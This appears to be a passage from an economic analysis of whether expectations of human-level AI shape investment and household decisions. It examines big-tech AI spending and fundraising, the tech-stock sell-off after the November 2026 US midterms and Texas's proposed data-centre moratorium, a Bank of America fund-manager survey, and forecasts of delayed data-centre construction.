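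Shareholders have not always been persuaded that companies should spend more on AI. Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 when Zuckerberg said he wanted to be sure the company was not "underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Meta raised its spending anyway, which it could do while its profits covered the cost.

Large technology companies are finding it harder to fund their investment from their own cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in, while Microsoft did not. Business Standard reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Companies that need outside money have to consider what investors think, so professional investors' expectations may affect spending more in 2027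 than in 2025.

### Small investors and households

There is much less evidence about small investors. No published study seems to have compared when people expect human-level AI with what they own. Even a strong link would need careful interpretation, because someone who buys Nvidia shares may only expect chatbots to be profitable for a few years.

Until now, small investors have also had few ways to buy shares in the companies most openly trying to build AGI. Anthropic published the prospectus for its IPO in the last week of October 2026. Once its shares trade, researchers could survey the people who buy them.

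Human-level AI should matter even more for decisions about saving, education and careers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' labour and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. In the model, households that expect this compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially before AI replaces any workers.

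The model describes what far-sighted people would do, but real households could respond in opposite ways. A translator who expects to lose her income by 2032 might save more, while her brother might expect AI to make everything cheap and stop paying into his pension. If such responses offset each other, average saving won't change, even though the forecast changed what both of them do. Most people also can't borrow against future income as the Ramsey rule assumes, because no bank will lend against a pay rise that AI might bring in 2035.

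Polls on careers have recorded advice more than behaviour. Most respondents in the King's College London survey recommended vocational careers over university as protection from AI, but people can give that advice without expecting human-level AI, and they may not act on it. Menon and Zhang's experiment offers a small piece of contrary evidence, since reading that AI could soon replace many workers did not make people more supportive of public money for retraining. College enrolments and apprenticeships may shift in the next few years, but researchers would have to separate the effect of expectations from the effect of jobs that AI has already changed.

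### The sell-off after the midterms

The public can affect investment more directly by opposing local data centres. If residents or a governor block a data centre, the company has to build elsewhere, wait or spend less, whatever anyone believes about human-level AI. Investors seemed to take this possibility seriously in November 2026.

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, closed down 5.5% on Thursday 5 November, and the broader S&P 500 closed down 4.4%. The Nasdaq rose 1.09% on Friday, recovering less than a fifth of its loss (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*).

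The election is a plausible cause of the sell-off. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa had just been elected governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. An analyst quoted in HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off* said the state accounted for a material share of planned capacity. Shares in the companies that depend most on construction also fell furthest. During Thursday's trading, Nvidia was down 9%, its rival AMD 15% and three data-centre operators more than 14% each, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Alphabet was down only 2%.

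But the timing doesn't quite fit, because the results were known by Wednesday, when the wider market rose. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, suggests that investors took the results more seriously on Thursday because they had seen the first signs that business conditions had changed. One was a remark on Wednesday by Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, that building data centres in the United States was "going to be harder". Chip and data-centre shares had already fallen on Wednesday, so some investors may have reacted at once. Weak results from the chip company Qualcomm added to Thursday's selloff.

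AI shares were also falling before the election. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, which hurt the smaller companies that borrow heavily to build data centres. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record on 6 October. On 29 October, five days before the election, the four big spenders lost a combined $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Alphabet dropped 13% in one session, far more than on 5 November, when the supposed cause was political. By one common measure, American shares had been more expensive relative to profits than at any time since 2000, so modest bad news could have caused a large fall.

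The companies most exposed to a building ban are often also the ones with the most debt, so the pattern of losses can't show whether investors were reacting to a possible ban or to the debt. The election probably triggered a fall for which investors already had reasons. The $3.2 trillion that US shares lost that Thursday therefore doesn't measure what local opposition costs the industry. It is even weaker evidence about expectations of AGI, because an investor who expects AGI in 2029 would still sell CoreWeave if they thought Texas was about to stop issuing permits.

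### Fund managers a few days later

Bank of America ran its monthly survey of professional fund managers between 6 and 12 November. The main global results come from 169 people who manage $461 billion, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. The percentage of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the percentage holding less by 12 points, down from 37 in October, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006.

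*לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that 52% of respondents in November expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% considered an AI bubble the most serious risk, up from 23% a month earlier.

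EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) says Reuters linked the shift to worries that data-centre investment would slow after the midterms. That is possible, but the October results also came out between the two surveys and gave managers a reason to sell regardless of how Democrats did. Globes reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the bank published its findings, which may have affected some of the later answers.

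Only 3% of these managers expected a recession within a year, so they had not lost faith in the economy. They may not have changed their minds about AI's abilities either. The published survey questions don't cover when human-level AI will arrive, and a manager can expect it soon while believing that the companies building it are spending too much. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways were ruined even though railways transformed the century. If the bank added a question about arrival dates, it could check whether managers who expect AGI before 2030 hold different shares from those who don't.

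### Projects lost, delayed or moved

Within days of the November votes, analysts forecast how much data-centre construction the results might prevent. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, usually an optimist about technology, thought that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would now not be built. He expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk.

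Some data-centre projects may move abroad. McCormick said that every large data-centre company was now considering whether to build outside the United States. The Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban on data centres but would let local communities reject them, cites Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. But companies usually plan projects of that size long before they announce them, and Google might have built in Malaysia anyway to serve customers in Asia.

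Hinojosa's pledge will be a better test once she takes office. She has proposed a temporary pause on new approvals, but Republicans still control the Texas Senate, which limits what she can do through legislation. Democrats face fewer obstacles in Virginia, where a three-year moratorium on new approvals was proposed before the election. The analyst quoted by HeadTopics expected such measures to slow construction in those states and send some projects elsewhere, but not to stop the national expansion. Ives still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

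The four companies set their October plans before the vote, so those plans can't show its effect. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed other firms for delivering capacity late. When the companies present their plans for 2027, their reasons for any cut will matter as much as its size. If they cite refused permits in Texas or Ohio, that would show that local opposition had reduced investment. If they cite a higher cost of borrowing, that would suggest the cause was the worries investors already had in October.
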